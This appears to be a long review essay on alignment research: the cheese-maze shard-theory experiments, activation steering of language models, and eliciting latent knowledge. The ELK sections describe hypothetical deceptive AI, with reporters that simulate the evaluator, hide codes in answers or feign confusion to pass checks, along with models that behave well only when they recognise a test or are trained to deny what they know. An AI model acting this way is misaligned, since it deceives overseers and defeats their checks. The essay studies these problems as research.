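In training, the mouse had reached the cheese in nearly every episode. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square, so that the mouse had to choose between them. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. They then used logistic regression to try to predict from three distances whether it would reach the cheese in each maze.

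| Information used | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the mouse gets the cheese) | 71.4 |
| All three distances | 82.4 |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9 |
| Without the number of steps from the fork to the cheese | 81.9 |
| Without the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese | 81.7 |

The greater each of the three distances was, the less likely the mouse was to take the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. Shard theory predicts this, since the network had only received rewards near that corner.

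Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Because of the walls, that distance is irrelevant to the length of the walk, so an agent that cared only about reaching the cheese quickly should ignore it. The distance had a small effect, and leaving it out of the regression lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. When Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, with about 550 mazes for each, the effect had the predicted sign in nine, was zero in three and was reversed in one.

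The mouse also sometimes went neither to the cheese nor to the corner. Turner and colleagues had been looking for a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed these cases as exceptions. They later realised that this was a mistake and that the agent's goals were richer than those two.

### Redirecting the mouse

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Grietzer looked through them and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team found eleven channels like this by eye.

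To check what these channels do, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze and copied the eleven channels from that run into a run on the first maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, but also something else. The difference was much smaller when averaged over every square in a maze. The probabilities of the mouse's moves shifted by 1.26% with different cheese locations and 0.88% with the same one, which Turner found weaker than he would have expected.

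Then they tried moving the signal. They set a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5 at a place of their choosing. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and scored each target square by

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target and p₁ to p_t are the probabilities of the correct move at each step. In mazes of 13×13 squares the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

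These are averages per step, not success rates. A mouse with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it might still arrive after some wandering. The mouse was much easier to steer to squares near the route from its starting point to the top right than to distant ones. For the largest mazes, Turner estimated off the cuff that the edit would succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits the team did not find.

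### The cheese vector

The team's earliest intervention was cruder. Turner had read about work on "truth vectors" in language models and wondered whether a similar subtraction would make the mouse ignore cheese. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Put the mouse at its starting square and record the layer's activations with the cheese present.
2. Remove the cheese, change nothing else and record them again.
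3. Subtract the second record from the first. With only two activations, (1, 3) minus (0, 2) would give a cheese vector of (1, 1).
4. Subtract this vector from the layer's activations at every later step, wherever the mouse is.

In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made its behaviour incoherent, so the effect did not come simply from damaging the network. But adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

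Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since a stronger signal would change little if the network already detects the cheese. In many mazes the edited network behaved exactly as if there were no cheese, though in a few it did not. The team also made a "top-right vector" from a pair of mazes, one of them altered to open a path into the extreme corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Turner and colleagues speculated that similar vectors might change the values of language models, and research on that idea grew beyond the maze work.

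### Would a planner have done the same?

Turner claimed that the results falsify extremely confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximise reward in training. The network had learned to head for the top-right region, but he argued that this goal did not maximise reward in training, because the cheese could be on any free square in the region and the mouse still had to find it. A commenter doubted that anyone held the view Turner was attacking, since it would imply that networks simply memorise their training data.

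The behaviour rules out a planner that always wants the cheese and one that always wants the corner. A planner that values both and discounts whatever is far away is harder to rule out, because it would also take nearby cheese and skip distant cheese. But unlike the mouse, it would not value cheese more highly near the corner or respond to straight-line distance through walls. One could add both effects to the planner's fixed standard, but the standard would then only describe the mouse's habits. Shard theory therefore explains this network's behaviour better, mainly because of the corner effect.

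The interventions are weaker evidence. One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations, and that by motivation he means a circuit that pulls the mouse towards a target. The team added that different channels seemed to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. But the reader's objection still applies when deciding between the two pictures, because a perfect planner with a false belief about the cheese's location would also walk to the wrong square and ignore cheese it could not see.

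A commenter questioned the choice of network, asking whether a stronger agent would learn an explicit search algorithm and behave more as the rival picture predicts. Turner thought the network was already strong enough, because a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had also mastered the training mazes. He added that search is very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network, and that this one basically could not have learned it without a different architecture. That answer explains the result but also weakens the test, because a network that could hardly have become a planner provides little evidence about agents that could.

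The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it to train the agent's policy. He offered to bet at even odds that the resulting mouse would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by the first outcome and very surprised by the second. The experiment would have taken little effort, since both the code and the maze were public, but the discussion ended without anyone running it. Although this was the test on which the two sides disagreed most clearly, Turner said its result would do little to support or undermine shard theory as applied to language models, the systems that matter most. He reasoned that language models owe their abilities more to data and size than to elaborate reinforcement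 learning.

### Later experiments on similar agents

In September 2024 another researcher put the same 5×5 network in mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or corner, and in the middle it had no clear direction. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves when it was close and hardly affected them when it was far away. This fits the idea of an influence that switches on only in certain contexts, although an empty maze is unlike anything in the network's training.

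The researcher had also predicted, wrongly, that the later layers would lose information about the cheese when the mouse was far from it. Simple classifiers could detect from nearly every layer whether there was cheese anywhere in the maze, and they were 90% accurate even at the final output. The cheese's effect on the later layers did shrink with distance, and was mostly gone by about four squares along the diagonal. So the cheese shard, if there is one, seems to fade gradually, and no single layer turns it on or off.

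A more recent study used a smaller network from the same family and a game called Heist, in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem. It took the blue key first 93% of the time. An agent that searched for the quickest route to its reward would not do this, so on this point the result supports shard theory more clearly than most of the original maze data.

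The network's internals gave the theory less support. One claim Turner attributed to shard theory was that an agent's goals consist of small circuits that can be manipulated separately. In Heist, the researchers found no channels dedicated to particular keys. The same channels responded to every target, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52% of trials. Vectors like the cheese vector worked much less well. In an earlier layer, the best offset for the red key was positive instead of negative, and the researchers could not predict which value would select which target.

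They had more success with a method that relied on the layout of the maze. Negative activations marked the places the agent still had to visit, and setting them to zero in three arms of the cross sent it into the fourth arm every time. The keys are arguably stages of one task rather than separate goals, and most of the results come from a single snapshot of one network. But the results suggest that the cheese channels were separate partly because the game had only one object to find.

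### A theory without a definition

Interest in the theory itself has fallen sharply. The topic page lists 24 posts from 2022, 20 from 2023, six from 2024 and three from 2025, one of which invites applications for mentorship from Turner and Alex Cloud. Turner still works on alignment, but nobody appears to be extending shard theory in a sustained way.

Turner has said he stopped because he burned out before getting beyond the introductory material, felt he was failing to convey his intuitions, and grew tired of hearing from people who said they had known it all along. Theoretical progress also seemed less urgent while he had not confirmed that real networks develop several context-dependent shards, so he turned to experiments. Some of the complaints about originality had substance. One reviewer thought most of the theory's claims were true but already familiar from neuroscience and multi-agent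 models of the mind, and that the new ones were usually confused. A more sympathetic reader saw support for the theory in its resemblance to findings about the lamprey, a primitive fish whose brain regions compete for control of its muscles.

Critics also complained that the theory's advocates had neglected how a rational agent could emerge from a collection of shards. Turner disputed this, and had written about how an agent's shards might converge on something like a single objective. The question is important for alignment because an agent that starts with many partial values and later reconciles them might end up close to the rival picture.

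There is still no accepted formal definition of a shard. In 2022 one reader asked for the mathematics, including how many neurons a shard contains, whether that number changes and whether neurons can move between shards. Two years later, the researcher who tested the empty mazes still called the definition an open question. The topic page, last edited in January 2026, calls shards "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations", which would cover almost any part of a network that affects its output in some situations. There is also no agreed way to count the shards in the maze network, although anyone can download it and subtract a cheese vector.

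## Activation steering after it left shard theory behind

Subtracting a cheese vector requires no view about shards, and the same arithmetic works on language models. For every token of a text, a transformer keeps a long list of activations, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps 1,600 numbers per token. If two prompts differ mainly in one respect, then the difference between their activations should mostly reflect that respect. The simplest form of activation steering has four steps:

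1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer, h₊ and h₋.
3. Subtract them to get the steering vector, h₊ − h₋.
4. Run the model on any other prompt, add a multiple of the vector at the same layer, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

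If h stands for the ordinary activations in step 4, the new ones are

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where c sets the strength. A negative c pushes the model the other way. Suppose that the layer had only two activations, that they were (1, 2) on the new prompt, and that the steering vector was (3, −1). With c = 0.5, the model would continue from (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, −1) = (2.5, 1.5).

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called this activation addition. Three of the paper's seven authors had worked on the maze network, and a fourth, David Udell, had written an overview of shard theory. The team first tested GPT-2-XL with a vector made by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". When they added the vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions contained wedding-related words, compared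 with about 2% without steering. The vector barely changed the model's answers on 29,774 factual sentences. Vectors for other topics had weaker effects, and one for art had no effect.

A 2024 revision of the paper added results for newer models. In one test, the model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment.

| | OPT, unsteered | OPT, steered | Llama 3, unsteered | Llama 3, steered |
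|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive (% successful) | 44.5 | 56.4 | 41.7 | 66.9 |
| Positive to negative (% successful) | 17.5 | 43.2 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| Toxicity score on other prompts | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.108 |

These effects are real but modest, and on the reviews steering made the text 1.5 to 3 times less fluent by the paper's measure. The most striking sample texts also make the method look better than it is, because Turner and colleagues picked the best of three attempts for each vector, though they also published the other attempts and a list of vectors that failed.

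### Who invented steering vectors

Turner's team was not the first to steer a model by changing its activations. By 2016, researchers had found that adding a fixed vector inside an image generator could make a face smile. In 2020 another group altered a language model's activations with the help of a separate classifier. Subramani, Suresh and Peters introduced the name "steering vectors" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), two months before the first shard theory essays. They used gradient descent to find, for a given sentence, a vector that made a small version of GPT-2 produce exactly that sentence, and in the middle layers this worked almost perfectly. Then they averaged the vectors for 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and used the result to reverse the sentiment of other sentences. Activation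 addition also steers by subtraction, and the main difference is that it takes its vectors from two ordinary runs of the model instead of finding each one by optimisation.

Turner and colleagues describe another method, from Harvard, as independent of theirs. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on each attention head of a LLaMA model to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the heads with the most accurate classifiers and pushed those heads' activations towards the true side while the model wrote its answer. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Pushing harder made the answers less helpful. The work started from the observation that a classifier reading the activations could be about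 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers, which is much closer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge than to shard theory.

A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, drew on neuroscientists who explain thought through patterns of activity across populations of neurons instead of connections between individual ones. The paper's methods improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. It cited Turner's posts and paper among earlier work. Recent histories divide the credit similarly. For example, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) starts with the 2020 classifier method, credits Subramani and Turner together with more direct steering, and then lists Li and Zou.

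Activation steering would therefore almost certainly exist without shard theory. The maze work only gave one team a reason to expect the crudest version to succeed. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work on a few mazes, Turner put a 60% probability on the same trick being able to remove or modify a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% in early March, when other vectors failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% five days later, partly because he had learned of related work. He has since complained that the maze and GPT-2 papers get too little credit. His forecast showed impressive foresight, but he based it on an experiment rather than deducing it from the theory. One reader of the maze results praised them and then asked what they had to do with shard theory, apart from the team's name. In the GPT-2 paper, the theory appears only in a speculation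 that steering changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities".

### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts picks up everything that differs between them, including accidents of wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that Turner co-wrote, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. For N questions, the vector is

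v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer₊) − a(question, answer₋)]

where a is the layer's activations at the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, for five of the seven.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
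| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Steering often had an effect beyond that of an explicit instruction. A system prompt telling the model to be corrigible raised its corrigibility score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93. Adding the sycophancy vector, however, did not increase sycophancy on these questions. Steering hardly changed scores on a test of general knowledge, although larger multiples of a vector made the text worse.

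### Failures that averages conceal

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where steering raises the average but moves many individual answers the wrong way. They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how the difference between the model's raw scores for the desired and undesired answers changed. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these results, which is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

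For several datasets, the slope was negative on almost half of the inputs. This was partly due to simple biases in how the vectors responded to answer format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, and many worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No". Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they built the vectors, so balancing the data does not remove this bias. The vectors transferred reasonably well to new prompts, but they transferred best where the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, where steering is usually meant to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

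The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggested that one could predict success from the data. In a master's thesis at Tübingen, Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B and found that steering was more reliable when the individual pairs all pointed in roughly the same direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

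SNR = ‖μ‖² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

Here μ is the steering vector, ‖μ‖ is its length, and each variance is a total over all the activations in the layer. The ratio is high when the two groups of examples are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial data in which they knew a concept's true direction, and the ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector matched that direction. Researchers can therefore use a low ratio as a warning, before steering anything, that the vector may work poorly. But the experiments used only multiple-choice questions and did not test whether increasing the separation would improve steering.

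### Compared with simply asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with fine-tuning and with prompting, the simplest way to make a language model talk about a concept such as weddings. The comparison covered 500 concepts and two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For the steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues chose a separate strength for each concept using half of the instructions, then tested it on the other half.

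| Method | Average steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method introduced with the benchmark | 0.543 |
| Difference in means, as in activation addition with many examples | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

Difference in means did far better at detecting whether a concept was present in a text, where it was among the best methods. It scored 0.942, and guessing would score 0.5. So a direction can detect a concept well even if it is poor at controlling the model. The benchmark may exaggerate the gap in control, since its concepts tend to be particular words and topics, which are easy to request in a prompt. Corrigibility may be harder to get from a prompt alone, as the gain from combining the vector with a system prompt suggests.

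Later methods have narrowed the gap with prompting and fine-tuning. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained the intervention on preferences between responses and report that it is competitive with prompting. When they used it to suppress a concept, it also withstood prompts designed to get around an ordinary instruction. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders can come close to LoRA if a supervised procedure selects the features. Both methods require more data or training than subtracting one prompt's activations from another's.

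Turner ran into the same competition at Google DeepMind. He and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful with BiDPO, a method that trains a steering vector to favour correct answers when added and incorrect ones when subtracted. Plain averaging had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not work on Gemini 1.5. They trained on 256 TruthfulQA questions. With the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 points, while putting the same questions into the prompt raised it by only 4. With the second version of Gemini 1.5, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but prompting now reached 95% and LoRA did at least as well. The project ended because the newer models were so much better at learning from examples in a prompt that there was no longer any reason to use the vector.

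A labelling error had also misled them. It reversed the correct answers on a second test of made-up answers, which produced an apparent improvement. They concluded that the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA was a poor test, and that the vector might only have taught the model to spot patterns in it. This casts some doubt on the earlier truthfulness results, because Li and Zou both used the same benchmark.

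### Character traits and curved paths

Persona vectors apply the averaging method to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure starts from a plain-language description of a trait and generates the contrasting examples automatically. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups of examples. Adding it strengthens the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait, including one that fine-tuning has introduced by accident. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector. Researchers later made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five main personality dimensions used in psychology, and found that they could combine the vectors.

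These methods assume that a concept corresponds to a straight line in the space of activations, which is not true of the days of the week. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and found that the seven averages formed a loop. A straight line from Monday to Friday cuts across the middle of the loop, where the model's activations do not normally go. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows that partway along this line, the model starts to predict words that are not days. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations around the loop instead, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday.

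They repeated this with months, letters and ages. For each pair of answers, they also compared the distance between the two sets of activations with the distance between the model's two output distributions.

| Task | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

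Two other papers support Braun's suspicion that steering is unreliable for behaviours that a straight line represents badly. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model represented bell-shaped distributions of numbers, and steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 made the distribution far too wide by the time it reached 500. *Curveball Steering* (2026) used artificial data with adjustable curvature and found that the advantage of a curved method grew with the curvature. However, the clearest successes involve concepts with an obvious order, which the researchers knew beforehand. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues removed the need for labelled averages and a prescribed shape in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), but they too tested their method on arithmetic tasks of this kind, and nobody has yet mapped the curve for honesty.

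### Why so many people could join

Activation steering appears to have attracted the most newcomers of the four programmes, in large part because it needs little computing power. Panickssery and colleagues could make a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, and Bhattarai and Alhanai ran all their experiments on a single one. The main requirement is a model whose activations the experimenter can read and change. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't allow this, but many capable models are free to download.

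A beginner also needs very little theory. Turner and colleagues found most of their example prompts in minutes, and several of their most striking results came within Turner's first hour with the technique. Anyone who adds a wedding vector can check its effect by reading the output, which is easier than checking an LLC estimate, where there may be no sign that the sampler has gone wrong. Newcomers can then try to improve steerability or the AxBench score without settling what a value or a goal is.

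The result is many small studies. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites at least three single-author steering papers from 2026, one of them Braun's thesis. The method has also spread well beyond alignment. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR system using activation steering* (2026) applies it to speech recognition, with vectors that represent the difference between standard speakers and other groups.

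AI companies have also used steering in safety evaluations, mainly to investigate models. If evaluators suspect that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, they can try to suppress the activations linked to that recognition and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Worse behaviour is some evidence that they are right, but no change is harder to interpret, because the steering vector may not have suppressed the recognition, or may have done so on only some inputs.

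### The question about values

A typical steering experiment starts with a trained model and two sets of prompts, so it does not examine the history of reinforcement that shard theory was about. The maze team knew where the cheese had been during training and could ask whether the mouse's goals reflected that location. But GPT-2-XL had never been trained with reinforcement learning, so researchers could not learn from its response to a wedding vector how rewards affect a network.

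Successful steering is compatible with almost any account of values. A planner with one fixed objective would also need to represent concepts such as weddings or honesty, and interfering with those representations would change what it did. Failures are no more informative, since the leading explanations, noisy examples and curved representations, are compatible with both shard theory and its rivals. In some datasets, Tan and colleagues traced much of the variation between inputs to which answer was labelled A, so this variation is not clear evidence of the dependence on context that shard theory predicts, though it may resemble it.

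Persona vectors come closest to shard theory's original question, because researchers can use them to measure how much fine-tuning changes a trait. To test shard theory, researchers would also have to reward a behaviour in some contexts but not others, predict where the resulting trait should switch on, and check whether the vector's influence followed that pattern. None of these steering studies attempted this.

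## From eliciting latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

Li and colleagues could train classifiers to recognise true answers from a model's activations because people had already labelled the answers. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns questions that people cannot label reliably because the AI has information they lack.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's locks, traps and sensors. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another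 might let the thief tape a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens and leave with the real one. The footage would look the same. But the predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it could not have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond.

Extra cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues instead consider adding a reporter, a second output head that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The AI could then reject any plan for which the answer was no.

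### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on simple scenarios in which people are sure what happened, in the hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But two different reporters would get every training question right. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. They give the same answers until something fools the person, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. CoinRun had the same ambiguity between reaching the coin and moving right. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because it copies them and so gets the better score.

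Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They count an answer y as honest if, given what the agent has observed, its own model of the world makes no other answer more probable:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ

Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator whose feedback is always correct in training but who would make mistakes in some situation outside it. They prove that a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

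Like Santos-Grueiro's result about tests, the first theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it too leaves open the possibility of using something besides behaviour, such as the activations. It also establishes only that the bad outcome "may" occur, not how often. The frequency matters because a small change to CoinRun's levels greatly reduced the problem there.

### Builder and breaker

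Christiano and colleagues treated the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which the method produces a dishonest reporter. The builder must then either argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or propose another method. They chose this worst-case standard because a method that works on current systems might fail soon after AI becomes more capable than people, with little warning. They also thought it would be faster, since they could reject an idea without running an experiment.

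After the human simulator defeats the first method, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, invent tricks that other people would miss, and label the results. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. This reporter checks for every software vulnerability in the camera that people could think of. It matches every label the operator can supply, but it misses an attack based on physics that no person understands.

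The builder then gives people AI assistants to teach them the missing physics. The breaker points out that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training assistants that can explain it, and Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only a little to the resources the AI requires. So the builder searches directly for the picture of the world that makes the best predictions and asks people to adopt it. In the breaker's last story, that picture contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond. This problem, called ontology mismatch, is close to the pointers problem that motivates natural latents. The formal model of Friedl and colleagues excludes it by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables.

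Another approach is to make training favour the translator even when both reporters score equally well. Translating the predictor's state ought to be simpler than simulating a person, since the predictor has already located the diamond. But if the predictor tracks individual atoms, translating its state into "diamond" could be more complicated. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares another idea to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Klingon. An honest translator should be confused, while a fraud will keep producing translations. Developers could similarly attach the reporter to a different predictor and penalise it if its answers still made sense. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that checks which predictor it is attached to and acts confused if it is the wrong one.

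Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some of these counterexamples look far-fetched. The game can show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not whether one flawed method is safer than another. Without experiments, researchers therefore had no way to measure partial progress.

### What $274,000 bought

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to submit a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required new entries to overcome any counterexample ARC had already posted. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000.

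ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of the entries into families, each with a counterexample. Four of these families are described below.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's state | It treats that state as a random number and uses it to choose any story that fits the footage |
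| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | It hides a code in its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers after small changes in the predictor's activations | The predictor stores sentences, so a small change that inserts "not" reverses the meaning |
| Limit how many activations the reporter can read | What a person would believe may take fewer activations to work out than what is true |

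A prize meant that a proposal had survived the counterexamples already listed, usually because breaking it required a further pessimistic assumption about the world. ARC did not necessarily think a winning proposal would work. It was pleased by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and they overlapped more than it had expected. The contest showed that outsiders could quickly learn the builder's role of proposing solutions, but ARC still had to judge every proposal, and none solved the problem.

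### Reading the answer from the activations

Other researchers set aside the worst case and asked whether they could recover what present language models represent. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth without being told which statements are true. It starts by turning each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer yes and x⁻ with the answer no. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, gives each statement a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

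[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten question sets, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led a model to answer incorrectly.

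However, other properties besides truth also reverse between a statement and its negation. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that a probe could satisfy the CCS loss by detecting an irrelevant word, such as "banana", that they had inserted into the prompts. A typical person's beliefs are also mostly consistent, so a probe that detected human opinion could score just as well. CCS therefore has the same ambiguity as the reporter, although in present models the probe often finds something close to the truth.

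EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built on this work. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that simply asking a model is unreliable because training on human text rewards the most likely continuation, and people often write false things. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI created a better test using "quirky" models, fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained probes on the Alice prompts and then used them on the Bob prompts, where the model's output was wrong but the experimenters knew the right answer.

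The best method, a probe trained on labelled pairs of statements, recovered 89% of the gap between Alice's and Bob's contexts in how well the output separated true from false statements. It recovered 75% when the test questions were harder than any it had been trained on. The harder test is much closer to what ELK requires, because developers would also have to train on easy cases and rely on the probe in hard ones. But the models had learned both characters' answers from the fine-tuning data, so their developers could check everything the probe recovered.

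More recent experiments complicate the case for looking inside models. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A second language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various tools. In all three settings, the most effective tools needed no access to activations and simply supplied the first few words of an answer for the model to complete. Fine-tuning may have taught these models only a shallow habit of denial, which an unexpected opening gets around. A model that hid something for reasons of its own might therefore be harder to catch.

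*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also offers encouraging evidence for asking models directly. The study used many of a model's responses to infer a single probability for each case. In the most capable models, one direct request for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of that inferred belief, though weaker models did much worse. But the inferred belief also comes from the model's outputs, so a consistent human simulator would pass this test because its direct answers would agree with the rest of its behaviour.

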